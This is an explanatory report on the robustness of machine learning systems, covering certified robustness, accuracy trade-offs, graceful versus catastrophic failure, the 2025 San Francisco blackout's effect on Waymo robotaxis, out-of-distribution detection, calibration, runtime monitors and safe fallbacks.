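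A certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes from attacks not yet invented. But it applies to one image at a time, and it guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is right. The radius can also be small in practice. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet picture, allows each value to change by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The ImageNet test permits changing every value by 4 steps, which is a distance of about 6. Heavy snow or a sticker on a sign can easily change an image by more than 0.64. Adding more noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

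Exact verification analyses the network itself, without noise or sampling. Many networks consist of units that are either off or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network is linear and a solver can check it. But if a permitted change to the input could switch any of 50 units on or off, there may be more than 10¹⁵ combinations to check. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Faster methods calculate outer limits on each layer's output. Their proofs are valid, but they often fail to certify a robust network.

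An exact method either proves a robustness claim or finds a change to the input that disproves it, which makes it attractive for small networks in critical equipment. Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. But it requires thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee covers the result of a vote across runs rather than any single run of the network.

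### The price in ordinary accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of ordinary accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a problem with two classes and two kinds of feature. One strong feature agrees with the correct label with probability p, and the attacker can't reverse it. There are also many weak features, each only slightly informative, which together identify the class almost perfectly. The attacker can shift all the weak features a little, which is enough to make those of one class look exactly like those of the other. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, then

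robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 1% × 19 = 19%.

The limit arises because the classifier can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary disagreement between features. In 5% of ordinary cases, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. An attacker creates the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right, by reversing the weak ones. The classifier still follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, so it is right in at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of all cases. In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label. The classifier could get some of these right by going against every feature, but this wouldn't raise the limit because it would also cause errors in ordinary cases where the features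 agree.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. In this setting, giving up four percentage points of ordinary accuracy raises robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%.

More data can't help, because the limit applies to every possible classifier. But the limit assumes that the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time. Photographs may well contain more reliable robust features, since people are rarely fooled by changes this small. If so, at least part of the accuracy lost on real images is due to limitations in the data, networks and training methods.

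Results on CIFAR-10 support this. In 2020, one team found that training a large network with extra photographs raised its ordinary accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. A smaller network trained with extra photographs reached 89.5% and 62.8%, so size also helped on both measures. By 2023, another team had reached 93.3% and 70.7% with the same large design by using 50 million synthetic images. The closest ordinary network Bunzel found for comparison scores 95.3%, so the apparent loss of ordinary accuracy fell from 10 points to 2. This comparison somewhat favors the robust network, because the ordinary one had no extra images.

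Combining networks can also reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, the model with the highest robust accuracy scores 75.2% on ordinary images and 42.7% under attack. A system that mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust classifier scores 83.1% on ordinary images and 41.8% under attack, although it has to run two networks. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a trade-off can exist, but these results suggest that much of the measured loss of accuracy on photographs is avoidable.

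### When one kind of robustness weakens another

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, can make it less accurate on foggy images. RobustBench's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) suggests that this happens because adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail, so it relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disrupts.

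Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of image damage. On the full set of damaged images, the ordinary network scored 73.5%, and one of the adversarially trained networks, which also had extra training data, scored 82.8%. A group of compressed networks designed for such damage scored 92.8%.

Recent theory gives conditions under which training on small changes helps or harms performance under distribution shift. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied simple classifiers with two features. The core feature, like a bird's shape in the Waterbirds dataset, always matches the label. The misleading feature, like the background, matches the label in most of the training data but not all of it. They trained a classifier, altered the data to attack it, and trained a second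 classifier on the altered data. They then tested the second classifier on data where the misleading feature was useless for predicting the label.

The result depended on which feature separated the classes better. Suppose the core feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the background averages 2 and −2. An attack that moves each feature by 0.5 towards the wrong class shrinks the core averages to ±0.5 and the background averages to ±1.5. The background was twice as strong as the core feature and is now three times as strong, so the second classifier would tend to rely on it more. If the core feature had been stronger, the same attack would have increased its relative strength instead.

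In line with this, Wang, Pan and Wang found that the altered data reduced accuracy after the shift when the background was easier to separate than the core feature and matched the label in nearly all the training data. When the background matched the label less often, data altered by a limited amount per feature often improved accuracy. Such data also helped when the match was very strong but the core feature was easier to separate. These gains mostly disappeared when the limit applied to the alteration's total length instead. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but all the experiments used simulated data and linear classifiers. Developers can't yet use the theory to work out which case applies, because the separability of features in real photographs is hard to measure.

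Training a network on one type of disturbance can still leave it vulnerable to variations of that disturbance. Zimmerli and colleagues further trained an ordinary network on photographs covered by semi-transparent coloured shapes. The network then handled new arrangements of the shapes, but not new colours.

Methods that prepare for distribution shift directly also have a cost. One approach minimises the worst risk over all distributions within a chosen distance r of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived an upper limit on how far the resulting model falls short in the new conditions:

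shortfall ≤ L × (shift not covered by r) + penalty(r) + remainder

L is a constant that reflects how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data, and the remainder doesn't depend on r. Suppose the real shift has a distance of 3. Choosing r = 1 leaves a distance of 2 uncovered, and r = 3 covers all of it. Raising r to 5 increases the penalty without adding protection. A developer who knows roughly how large the shift will be can choose r accordingly. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without any information about the new conditions.

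## What separates graceful from catastrophic failure?

Every system fails under some conditions, so engineers also plan for failure. A failure is graceful if performance falls gradually and the harm is limited, noticed and recoverable. It is catastrophic if it is abrupt or severe and nobody can undo it in time.

### Reduced service and sudden collapse

In fault-tolerant engineering, graceful degradation means that a system keeps working at a reduced level after part of it fails. During a power cut, a building with a small generator can dim its lights and run its lifts more slowly. Most modern cars have two separate hydraulic brake circuits, so a leak in one leaves the driver with about half the braking force. If both circuits fail, a cable-operated parking brake can still slow the car.

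A brittle system works acceptably up to a limit and then collapses. An analogue television picture gets grainier as the signal weakens, while a digital picture stays almost perfect until it suddenly breaks up. The digital picture is better over most of the range, so tests that stop short of the limit can make a brittle system look stronger.

Brake designers know which parts can fail and what each failure does. Developers of a learned model have no such list, because its behaviour in fog depends on patterns that nobody chose. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt older engineering methods to this problem and want failures to stay detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. Together with the speed of the decline, that gives four questions to ask about any failure:

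- How steeply does performance fall as conditions worsen?
- How severe is the harm?
- Does anyone find out?
- Can anyone undo it?

The answers can differ within a single failure, as these invented cases show.

| Failure | Steep? | Severe? | Noticed? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lift stops between floors when a sensor breaks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A translation program makes more mistakes as texts get more technical, but its sentences stay fluent | No | Usually not | No | Yes, once a reader spots the mistakes |
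| An agent deletes the wrong archive, reports it at once and has no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### How steeply performance falls

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, trained networks to read handwritten digits in images with little or no noise, then tested them at ten increasing noise levels. For each training method, they picked the three networks out of 20 that did best at the fourth level and looked at their results at the next two. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Spectral decoupling and Mixup are training methods meant to help networks cope with new conditions.

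| Network | Training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral decoupling | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Small network | Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

The top two rows are almost equal at level 4, but by level 6 the ordinary ResNet-50 has lost 43 points and the other has lost 21. The exact gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three networks and the ordinary ones varied widely at level 6. Mixup helped the small network a great deal and hurt the large one.

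The likely cause is that the network learned a shortcut. When Li, Hong and colleagues looked at which parts of an image mattered most, a network with ordinary training relied on small local details, while a more robust one relied more on the digit's overall shape. Local details predict the digit well until strong noise obscures them, and then accuracy collapses.

A single number for steepness comes from operations research. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, define the fragility of a decision as the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

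E_P[loss] ≤ τ + k × Δ(P, P₀) for every distribution P

Here P₀ is the nominal distribution, usually that of the training data, and Δ(P, P₀) is the distance between it and another distribution P. The baseline τ is the average loss the developer is willing to accept. Under the inequality, the average loss can exceed τ by at most an amount proportional to Δ(P, P₀).

Take models A and B from the earlier comparison of sign classifiers, which mislabel 50% and 10% of roadworks signs. Such signs normally make up 1% of cases. Suppose that only this share can change, that the distance is the size of the change, and that the developer accepts an error rate of 3%. The worst case for both models is a road with nothing but roadworks signs, so

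k for model A = (0.50 − 0.03) / 0.99 ≈ 0.47

k for model B = (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.99 ≈ 0.07

If the share of roadworks signs rises from 1% to 30%, these values guarantee that A's error rate stays below about 17% and B's below about 5%. The actual rates would be 15% and 4.4%. A small k therefore guarantees that average performance declines slowly under any shift the distance covers, including untested ones.

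The value of k means little without τ. If the developer accepted a 50% error rate, model A's fragility would be zero, because its error rate can never exceed that. If the developer accepted only 1%, model B would miss the target even in ordinary conditions, where its error rate is 2.1%, and no finite k would satisfy the inequality.

Fragility also doesn't show whether performance declines steadily or drops suddenly, because it measures every loss along a straight line from ordinary conditions. A classifier whose error rate climbs evenly from 3% to 45% as the disturbance grows can have the same k as one that stays at 3% until the disturbance is almost at full strength and then jumps to 45%. Telling them apart requires tests at several strengths of disturbance, like those with the noisy digits.

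Long and colleagues designed the measure for developers to minimise. They argue that people find it easier to name a loss they could accept than to choose in advance how large a shift to guard against, as other robust methods require. Accepting a slightly higher loss in ordinary conditions usually allows a lower k. Li, Mao and colleagues compared the guarantees of the two approaches. Choosing a shift size works better when the developer knows how large the shift will be. Minimising fragility can work better when the developer knows the direction of the shift but badly underestimates its size.

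Machine learning researchers have only recently taken this up. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined several classifiers that sort questions by type. Some were very accurate at first but got worse quickly as the mix of questions changed, while others started less accurate but held steady. A weighted combination chosen for low fragility was more accurate than any single classifier across the range of shifts. *Iterative Robust Satisficing* uses the same objective to train a neural network's parameters directly.

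### How severe the harm is

Fragility limits an average, and an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a scheduling program and a drug-dosing program each fail on 1% of tasks. Every failure of the scheduling program costs 1. For the dosing program, one failure in a hundred costs 10,000 and the rest cost 1. The expected costs per task are

scheduling: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

dosing: 0.01 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000) ≈ 1.01

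The two programs have the same error rate, but the dosing program's failures do about a hundred times as much harm on average. Nearly all of that harm comes from one task in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would produce about ten failures from each program, with a 90% chance that none is a disaster. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster to show that disasters are rarer than one in 10,000.

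Counting costs instead of errors helps, but a low k still doesn't rule out disasters. Suppose the hospital accepts an average cost of 2 per task and the dosing program has a k of 0.1. After a shift of size 1, the average cost is guaranteed to be at most 2.1, which still allows a failure costing 10,000 about once in every 4,800 tasks. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a version of fragility that limits the probability of missing a target. That doesn't limit how bad a miss can be, so a developer who worries about disasters has to look for them separately.

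### Whether anyone finds out, and whether it can be undone

A silent failure is a wrong output that a system gives with no sign of error. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. They also cite Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. In both cases the wrong text looked much like correct text.

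Silent failures can also arise between components that each seem to work. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. Because the search found a real document and the model described it fluently, no single part appears to have broken and nothing triggers an alarm.

The harm from a silent failure grows with the time it takes someone to notice. A program that makes ten harmful errors a day will have made ten if someone catches the fault after one day, and 1,000 if it takes 100 days. A small silent fault can therefore do more harm than a large obvious one. Monitors that raise an alarm and models that decline to answer can make some of these failures visible.

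Noticing a failure helps most if there is still time to act. A user can quickly fix an agent's mistake in a draft email, but may be unable to take it back once the email is sent. Developers can often make failures easier to reverse without improving the model. For example, they can hold an agent's deletions for 30 days before making them permanent, or require a person to confirm large payments. These measures protect against mistakes that nobody predicted, but they slow the system down and don't help with harms that take full effect immediately.

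### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to the utility's account in Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, whose robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day.

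Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treated them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

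For the first few hours they worked in this one too. In a later filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems until about 5 pm, when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and began sending cars to park or return to their depots. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as general congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After at least 63, someone had to retrieve it, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

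The stopped cars got in the way of emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three cases. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car at the substation fire, another car blocked a unit on its way to a second fire, and a third delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

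### Why a sensible fallback failed

A fallback is a simpler behaviour that takes over when the main one can't be trusted. Stopping to wait for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car. It works only if confirmation arrives quickly and the stopped car does little harm in the meantime. Neither condition held when many cars needed confirmation at once.

An invented example shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal day each car needs help about once every 100 minutes, which makes 8 requests a minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, more than 20 will need it at once less than 0.01% of the time. If requests doubled, waits would still be short.

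Now suppose a blackout makes every moving car send a request once every 20 minutes. The fleet sends 40 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 20. The backlog grows until about 400 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving then send only as many requests as the workers can handle. Each waiting car is stuck for about 20 minutes. A fivefold rise in demand has stopped half the fleet. In reality the result could be worse, since stopped cars block moving ones and create new problems for the same workers.

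Waymo hasn't published the figures needed for this calculation for the real fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, according to SFCTA. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 such workers, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but doesn't report how many were on duty that evening.

The same problem affects any safety calculation that treats identical systems as independent. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss only one error in 10,000. If they are copies of one model, they may miss mostly the same errors, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong joint failure rate.

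### What critics said and what Waymo changed

Waymo described the blackout as a novel challenge. It told the regulator that its cars had handled inactive signals successfully in the vast majority of situations, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for new state rules to address. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, said the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power, and Philip Koopman called it a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and blamed an "operational management failure".

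In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested early on that a poor system for queuing and prioritising requests could make delays spiral. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company manages each car separately.

The critics are more convincing on whether Waymo could have foreseen the problem. In its first account, the company acknowledged that it was now refining the checks to match the current size of its fleet. Waymo's defense of the driving itself is stronger, given how many dark signals the cars crossed. But those crossings are little evidence of what happens when remote help runs short, and the company was slow to release data that shows this. At a hearing in January, it declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets,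 according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo said at the March hearing it could now send instructions to the entire fleet, so that cars at dark signals wouldn't need to contact a remote worker. This removes the bottleneck for blackouts, but it removes a check on each car's judgement, and a mistaken instruction could now affect every car in the region at once. San Francisco wants more general preparation. SFMTA asked the regulator to require emergency plans that companies test with the city, and to make the requirements stricter as fleets grow.

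Later events support the city's request. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor wrote to the state that the manual overrides meant for public safety workers had reportedly not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. In November, the company paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

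When more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused all service in San Francisco before they arrived, starting at 4 am on November 23 (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). A full shutdown is the largest possible drop in service, but this one was announced, easy to reverse and much less dangerous than hundreds of cars stuck in floodwater. It is a good fallback while people have other ways to travel, but it will do more harm as more people come to depend on the cars. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that suspending robotaxis can't be a permanent answer, because hospital staff and night workers still need to get to work and back.

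## How can a system notice that it is out of its depth?

A system that can't handle an input may still avoid harm if something detects that the input is unfamiliar or the answer doubtful, and the system then withholds its answer or switches to a simpler behaviour, reaches a safe state, and later returns to normal. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) want designers to decide in advance what signal each safeguard will measure, what action it will trigger, and who is responsible when a case needs to be escalated. Detection achieves little if a later step fails. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars detected the dark traffic lights and stopped, but remote help came too slowly.

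### What can be unfamiliar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic sign detector for European roads to show that a system can be out of its depth in several ways. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, which engineers call its operational design domain. A rare European sign is an edge case inside that domain. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training.

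A detector of unusual inputs has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign and the rare one. It will probably miss a sign that is common in the training data but that the model never learned, because nothing about the photograph is unusual.

### Why confidence misleads

The cheapest warning signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a score z for each label and usually converts the scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax:

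probability of label i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

Suppose the scores are 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit 50" and 0 for "no entry". The probability of "stop" is then about 94%. A developer could set a threshold of 90% and have the system withhold any answer below it.

This number can mislead when the input is unfamiliar. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed labels, even if the sign in the photograph isn't on the list. They also depend on the gaps between the scores, and these gaps can grow as an input moves away from the training data. If a strange photograph doubles all three scores, to 8, 2 and 0, the model's confidence in "stop" rises to 99.7%, even though the photograph may not show a stop sign.

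Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To check this, testers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Developers can correct an overconfident model by dividing all its scores by a constant, which they choose using validation data. Dividing the scores above by 2 lowers the confidence in "stop" from 94% to 74%. If the model is right about 74% of the time on such photographs, it is now well calibrated. But if it produces the same scores in fog and is right only 45% of the time, its confidence will still be 74%, because the developers chose the constant using photographs taken in clear weather.

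In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found this pattern in models for images, text and online advertising. Calibration got worse as the inputs shifted further from the training data, and corrections that worked on ordinary data were no longer enough. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on most tests. One reason is that such networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as the copies of ResNet-50 did, which makes the average less confident.

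Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) trained 420 classifiers to compare five methods that act during training and ten that correct the scores afterwards. Even an elaborate correction has the same weakness as the constant in the fog example if it is fitted only to familiar data. Agents built on language models need calibration for whole tasks rather than single labels.

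### Measuring distance from the training data

Another kind of detector measures how far an input is from the training data, without using the model's confidence. These detectors usually compare features, meaning the numbers a network calculates shortly before it outputs a label. Comparing pixels directly works badly because moving a sign slightly changes most of them.

For each label, the detector stores the average value μ of every feature in the training images and its standard deviation s. A simple version of the distance to a new image with features f is

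distance = √[sum over features i of ((f_i − μ_i) / s_i)²]

Suppose stop signs have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on one feature, and an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on another. An image with the values 13 and 4 is at a distance of 3, while one with the values 10 and 7 is at only 1.5, because stop signs normally vary more on the second feature. The detector finds the nearest label and flags the image if that label is too far away. Developers often set the distance limit so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

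A distance detector can flag an image that the classifier labels confidently. But training mostly preserves the features that help separate the known labels. A new temporary sign with the shape and colours of a speed limit sign may therefore have features close to those of ordinary speed limit signs, if the network never had to learn the details that distinguish it.

No detector that judges inputs one at a time can catch every shift. Any such detector accepts some set of inputs and flags the rest, so it will miss a shift that brings only inputs from the accepted set. It could avoid such misses only by flagging everything. A monitor that examines many inputs together can detect that some have become more common, but it can't detect a concept shift, in which only the correct labels change.

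### A separate monitor

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's behaviour against fixed rules while the model is in use. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. Their rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. They wrote the rule in a formal language and used software to turn it into a monitor, which used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

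All the tests took place in a driving simulator. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 scenes had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of these scenes without giving any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of them, low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised the alarm because a person at close range had vanished without leaving the area.

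In both of the failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the rule and propose a new one: a real pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". On the road, however, the monitor has no list of real pedestrians to check against. If it relies on the same camera and the same network's labels, it shares the network's blind spot, so it would need separate evidence, for example from lidar. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, points out that even duplicate parts may share software, calibration or a power supply.

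The sample also included only 31 failures, so the true detection rate could plausibly lie between about 79% and 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur in as many as 3.6% of ordinary scenes. A car that met 100 such scenes a day might then brake unnecessarily three or four times, which is dangerous if another car is close behind.

### When warnings come too often

A monitor can separate failures from normal operation very well and still interrupt too often. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, simulated a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the arm's successes from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. They then fitted a simple detector that used the network's internal activity to recognise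 the steps just before a failure.

In failed attempts with the rectangle, the detector scored a step just before the failure higher than an earlier step about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the camera image was shifted instead, the figure fell to 69%. The 97% is probably inflated, because the attempts used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks and starting positions.

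The detector still raised an average of 3.3 warnings per attempt when the images were undisturbed. Some of these may have been justified, since the arm often failed on those attempts too. But a robot that stopped for every warning would get little done, and its operators would soon be tempted to switch the detector off.

### Passing cases on

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can abstain, meaning it declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another system. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs and gets 2% of the 900 familiar ones and 40% of the 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. It makes 58 errors, an overall error rate of 5.8%.

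If we now add a monitor that flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, it flags 90 + 45 = 135 cases. The classifier answers the other 865 and makes about 21 errors, a rate of about 2.4%. This assumes that, within each group, the monitor is no more likely to flag an error than a correct answer.

The second column below shows what happens if 600 of the 1,000 inputs become unfamiliar and the monitor works exactly as well as before.

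| | 100 unfamiliar inputs | 600 unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the monitor | 5.8% | 24.8% |
| Cases passed on | 135 | 560 |
| Cases the classifier still answers | 865 | 440 |
| Error rate on those cases | 2.4% | 7.2% |

The monitor prevents many more errors after the shift, but reviewers have more than four times as much work. The answers the classifier still gives are wrong more often than its answers were before the shift without a monitor. A developer who promised an error rate of 2.4% after testing the monitor under the original conditions would now see about three times that rate.

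The figures for the remaining cases also leave out the reviewers' own errors. In the original conditions, the classifier would have been right on about 98 of the 135 cases it passed to reviewers. Those who see its proposed answers will find that most are correct and may start to approve them without looking closely. If they approved everything, the overall error rate would return to 5.8%.

How cautious the system should be depends on the costs. If a reviewer is always right, the system should answer a case itself only when

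(1 − confidence) × cost of an error < cost of a review

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should answer without review only when its confidence is above 95%. This rule fails when confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose that after a change of camera, only 75% of the answers above the threshold are right. Each of these answers then has an expected cost of 0.25 × 20 = 5 reviews, but the system still gives them all without review.

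### A cascade that passed on nearly everything

*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a system that checks farmers' photographs of maize in Kenya for crop insurance. Its design accounts for the unequal harm from errors, since a missed case of damage can deprive a farmer of a payout, while a false alarm mainly leads to extra checking. The first model estimates the probability that a crop is damaged. If the estimate is above a threshold, the photograph goes to a second model, which decides whether the cause is drought or weeds.

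One test used 3,571 real photographs, with artificial sensor noise added to the first model's copies. The noise raised the share of photographs sent to the second model from 85.6% to 96.8%. The share of damaged crops sent on rose from 96.9% to 99.7%, so the system missed less damage. In a second test in the same paper, the noise raised the share of photographs sent on to only 92.6%, and the system missed about as much damage as without noise.

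Hagbe and colleagues describe this as a safe way to fail, because the first model refers more cases when its images are poor. But the model estimates only the probability of damage, not how poor or unfamiliar an image is, and this noise happened to raise the estimate. The noise had a similar effect on an ordinary single model, which correctly identified 91% of damaged crops without noise and 97% with it. A different disturbance could lower the estimates, and the same design would then miss damage without warning.

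The caution also led to false diagnoses. The second model has no label for healthy crops, so it misdiagnoses every healthy crop it receives. With clean images, it misdiagnosed more than half of all healthy crops, and with noise in the first test, 89%. Someone would have to check these cases before the insurer paid.

The second model received clean copies of the photographs in these tests. When both models received noisy copies instead, the second model's score for recognising drought fell by 36%. Passing a case on helps only if the person or system that receives it has better information or better judgement.

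### Reaching a safe state in time

Some systems are already moving when an alarm is raised, so they can't hand over the case and wait. Yang and Wang describe three responses to an alarm. A fail-safe system enters a minimal-risk state, such as a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup that can keep the service running, ideally a simpler one that doesn't use AI. A fail-degraded system keeps operating with reduced capability, as when a car slows down and leaves a larger gap.

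Stopping isn't always the safest choice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of robots that are balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may need to put its load down or move to a stable position first. Designers also have to reserve enough power and braking capacity for this fallback, so that the fault that triggers it doesn't also disable it.

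The response must be fast enough as well:

time to detect + time to switch + time for the fallback to work < time until harm is unavoidable

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated humanoid robot. The monitor is a network that estimates whether a balancing routine could still bring the robot to a stable standstill within three seconds. A second network learns to copy the first one's estimates on the training data. The two tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. When the disagreement is large, the monitor switches the robot from walking to balancing, just as it would if the robot were about to fall.

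The simulated robot received pushes of increasing length, with 4,096 trials at each length. The table shows the results for the longest pushes. In the impaired version, the walking program received very noisy data and its sensors sometimes cut out.

| Walking program | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Trials in which the monitor intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
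| Impaired | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal program, the monitor raised no false alarms when the robot walked undisturbed, and it predicted every fall. But it prevented only about a quarter of the falls after the longest pushes, because the balancing routine couldn't always keep the robot upright. The robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall. That may be long enough to bend the knees or protect the head, but not to ask a person what to do. With the impaired program, the monitor prevented more than half of the falls, but it intervened in nearly every trial, so the robot did little uninterrupted walking.

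Feng and colleagues also demonstrated the monitor on a real robot, without measuring how often the robot fell. They expect real robots to fail less often than simulated ones because the simulation included a wide range of random variation, but the demonstration doesn't test that prediction.

### Returning to normal

A system that has reached a safe state also needs a rule for leaving it. Feng and colleagues' robot keeps balancing until it stands still. For more complex machines, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends restoring the conditions the task requires before resuming work, and deciding separately whether to permit the restart. For example, a robot that has dropped a tool shouldn't continue as if it were still holding the tool.

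A system that resumes normal operation as soon as its warning signal falls below the threshold can switch back and forth between normal and fallback modes. Engineers often prevent this by requiring a stronger sign of safety to resume than to continue. A car that slows down when visibility drops below 100 metres might wait until it has stayed above 150 metres for a minute before speeding up. The drawback is that the system takes longer to return to normal after a brief disturbance.

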